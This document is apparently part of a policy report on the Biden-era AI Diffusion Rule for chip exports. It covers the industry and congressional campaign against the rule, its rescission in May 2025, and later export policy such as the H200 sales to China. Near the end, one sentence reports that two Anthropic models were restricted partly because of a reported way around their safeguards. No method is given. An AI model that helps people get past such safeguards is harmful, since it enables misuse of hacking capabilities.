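The rule would have affected American companies differently, though AAF writes about costs to "U.S. firms" as a group. Chipmakers want as many customers as possible, while an approved cloud company can profit when its competitors cannot buy chips. Some AI developers also saw the limits on building abroad as a benefit. The AI company Anthropic told BIS in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that any changes to the rule should help ensure that American firms build the coming AI infrastructure in the United States.

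## The industry campaign and the end of the rule

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, later said that he and the committee's senior Democrat had urged the Biden administration not to adopt the rule, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. BIS published it anyway, leaving opponents four months to persuade Trump's officials before the compliance date of May 15, 2025.

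### The first objections

In a statement when the rule came out, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, and argued that it would weaken American companies without improving security. Rather than propose amendments, he praised the first Trump administration's approach and hoped for a return to it. His complaint that BIS was controlling technology found in ordinary gaming PCs was misleading, because the rule largely spared gaming cards.

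Think tanks soon criticized the rule too. On January 13, Daniel Castro of ITIF argued that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might choose China, since only the United States was threatening to cut them off. He added that American developers of closed models would face controls that foreign rivals could avoid by using open ones. Brookings published its critique ten days later. AAF's two main economic arguments, about lost sales and Chinese competition, were therefore already public by late January.

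Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's choice to run BIS, told senators in February that he had reservations about the rule and would review it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*. In March a Commerce official said it was too early to tell what the administration would do.

### Letters and comments in April

Seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter on April 11 that became public on April 14, according to Deccan Herald's *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule* (2025). The full text is in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a release from the office of Senator Roger Wicker, one of the signers.

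The senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before May 15. They predicted that Tier 2 buyers would turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes" or develop their own technology outside US controls, but did not estimate the sales at risk. They also objected to Israel's place in Tier 2. The letter overstated the restrictions by claiming that only Tier 1 countries would have access to American technology, though it went on to describe the limits within which Tier 2 countries could buy it.

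The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, sent BIS an 11-page comment on April 15. It filed a month before the deadline to give the administration time to make changes. The association complained that BIS had not formally consulted the industry, and most of its objections concerned the rule's design:

- BIS had invented three tiers instead of using the country groups already in its regulations, which would complicate compliance.
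- BIS had left "more than 20" NATO allies out of Tier 1. The actual number was 19, since 13 of NATO's 32 members, including the United States, were in Tier 1.
- BIS might count the same silicon against the country caps several times as it crossed borders during production, because of how the rule interacted with another BIS rule on chip factories.
- BIS might not have the staff and money to enforce the rule. The administration had recently cut its budget for the year by 10.5 percent.

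Double counting could have made the caps much tighter. If BIS had counted an order for 10,000 H100s twice, the order would have used about 40 percent of a country's cap instead of 20 percent. But BIS could have corrected this and moved more allies into Tier 1 without dropping the rule. The association objected more broadly to the caps themselves, which it expected to push buyers toward foreign suppliers even when those suppliers had worse technology.

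Anthropic, by contrast, asked the administration in its April 29 comment to keep and strengthen the rule, and to leave it in force while making any changes. It warned that Chinese companies would use a pause to stockpile chips, as they had with the H20. They had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the administration restricted the chip in April. Anthropic also cited a case in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Like BIS, the company saw a worldwide license requirement as the remedy.

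Anthropic also answered the argument about lost sales, writing that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build everywhere at once, so limits abroad would bring more data centers to the United States. On Chinese competition, it calculated that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. That difference would matter less to a buyer who had reached a cap and could not get the Nvidia chip.

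Anthropic wanted BIS to cut the exception for small orders because smugglers could use it. It valued the existing allowance of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. It also suggested letting Tier 2 countries with strong security earn more chips or move to a better tier, and asked for more enforcement funding. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these proposals, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of scarce chips.

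The next day two Republican House members, Rich McCormick of Georgia and Scott Franklin of Florida, asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule or change its basic structure. In their letter (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025), they argued that lost foreign sales would reduce the revenue that pays for the next generation of chips. They also feared that China would fill the gap, as they thought it had done in 5G mobile networks.

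A May 12 op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *Don't let AI slip away*, is evidence that Nvidia was in contact with the rule's opponents in Washington. The writer, apparently McCormick, claimed to have led the effort to change the rule and described a recent conversation about AI policy with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The op-ed does not show that Nvidia was involved in the House letter.

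### The decision in May

On May 7 the administration confirmed that it would rescind the rule. A BIS spokesperson called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. Nvidia and Senator Pete Ricketts's office (2025) welcomed the decision. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, posted the next day that the rule "must go". According to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025), he later complained that it had restricted the global spread of American technology.

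Microsoft had also criticized the rule, but Brad Smith, its president, told Cruz's committee on May 8 that the government should keep the controls that prevent chips from reaching China or the wrong users. He wanted Congress to help get rid of the caps on Tier 2 countries. He thought the caps had given 120 countries reason to believe they could not count on American companies for the AI they needed.

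Smith's argument applies even to countries whose orders were well below their caps. A government planning data centers for the next decade might have chosen a non-American supplier merely because it feared a future shortage. But Smith gave no examples of lost contracts. Microsoft had less reason than Nvidia to oppose security conditions, since it could have applied for universal status.

Also on May 8, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They accepted several of the industry's complaints but proposed keeping a revised tier system. They wanted to put the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland in the top tier, give other countries a clear way to join it, and raise India's cap. Large cloud companies would still have to build most of their AI computing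 power in the United States, but would no longer face the 7 percent limit for each Tier 2 country, which the scholars thought did little for security.

Like Anthropic, they wanted a smaller exception for small orders, because a company could abuse the exception by buying through shell organizations. They proposed a limit of about 300 H100s per buyer per year, doubling annually for three years as chips improved.

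The Carnegie scholars also expected problems without a general framework. BIS had put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. New controls there might move it again. Separate deals with each country would avoid fixed tiers, but officials would have to negotiate dozens of them. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company.

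BIS formally announced the rescission on May 13 in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kessler, by then head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The European Commission welcomed the decision, telling the Associated Press that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk".

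BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. It warned companies that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US export controls. It said exporters might need a license if they knew their chips would train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China. It also listed warning signs of diversion and checks sellers should make. According to Jenner & Block, the guidance mostly restated existing policy. But the Huawei warning bears on the critics' main fear, because it gave buyers a legal reason to avoid the most obvious Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

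BIS also said it would publish a regulation formally rescinding the rule and later issue a replacement. It is unclear whether BIS ever published that regulation. An announcement and an order not to enforce a rule do not repeal it, so without the regulation, a later administration could in principle withdraw Kessler's instruction and start enforcing the rule.

### AAF's part in the outcome

AAF published two texts that discussed the tier system while the rule stood: Luna's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership* and the paper on the planned AI strategy. Its papers on the H20 and the GAIN AI Act, and its column on the AI Action Plan, came after May 2025, so they cannot have influenced the decision.

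Luna's objections were similar to those of the industry and its supporters in Congress. The senators and the SIA also expected buyers to turn to foreign suppliers, and the House members also worried about revenue for research and about rigid tiers. Luna looked back on DeepSeek's January release, so she probably wrote after Nvidia, ITIF and Brookings had made their cases. Her paper includes Nvidia's complaint about "bureaucratic control" and credits the company. This citation documents Nvidia's influence on the American Action Forum, but it is not evidence that Nvidia commissioned or paid for the paper.

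AAF was also more cautious than Nvidia and the senators, since it did not explicitly ask for repeal. Its March paper reported that OpenAI wanted to keep a tiered system with changes, that Anthropic wanted stricter chip controls, and that Google and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted to balance security and competitiveness. AAF's own recommendation was closest to that of Google and the Chamber.

Luna had raised all three concerns that BIS cited in May: innovation, regulatory burden and relations with other countries. BIS did not mention her main economic argument, about sales lost to Chinese suppliers. The three concerns were so common by then that BIS could have taken them from almost any of the rule's critics.

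There is no direct evidence that AAF changed any official's mind. The two congressional letters and the BIS announcement do not cite AAF, and it does not appear to have testified about the rule or signed a joint letter against it. It might have filed one of the comments in the BIS docket, though its compendium of AI work does not list one. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* described the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. Kessler had expressed doubts in February, before most of the letters and comments arrived.

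### Export policy since the rule

The promised replacement had still not appeared on July 31, 2025, when Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, joined a bipartisan letter asking for one. According to the Senate Banking Committee (2025), the signers agreed that the Diffusion Rule had been too complicated and burdensome, but wanted its successor to keep most AI infrastructure in the United States and require strong security abroad.

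The administration turned first to promoting exports. In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of American companies selling chips, models and software together. The department began inviting proposals on March 16, 2026, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The same analysis described a tiered system for reviewing chip exports that would operate alongside the program. The administration had reportedly drafted such a system to replace the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew the draft in March. It does not appear to have issued a general replacement since.

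Its policy on selling chips to China changed more. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed the main conditions:

- The chip's TPP must be below 21,000, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples.
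- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the chips cannot go to military users.

If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could have sought licenses to send up to 200,000 to China. That is four times the ordinary three-year cap BIS had planned for Poland. BIS could still refuse any application, and Pillsbury thought companies might struggle to meet the conditions.

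The government collects its 25 percent through a tariff. The new policy covers only chips exported from the United States, so companies must first import chips made in places such as Taiwan. The tariff applies to those imports but exempts nearly all domestic uses. Pillsbury concluded that in practice the tariff falls on chips bound for China. The arrangement resembles the payment for H20 sales that Westling had criticized at AAF, but the rate is higher.

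CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts feared production for China would take manufacturing capacity from American customers. Their concern is almost the reverse of AAF's, since it assumes that chips are scarce and that foreign sales can leave fewer for American buyers. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate in June 2026 that chip policy had become less clear. The administration still said that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips should not go to China.

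In 2026 the administration also restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The American Action Forum attributed this to concern about the models' hacking abilities and a reported way around their safeguards. The Diffusion Rule had not restricted access to models over the internet.

Congress has been considering tighter limits on chip sales to adversaries. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require a certification to Congress 30 days before BIS approves such a sale. Later in the year the Foundation for American Innovation urged lawmakers to put several export control bills into the defense act for fiscal year 2027, after reports that the Senate's version included them.
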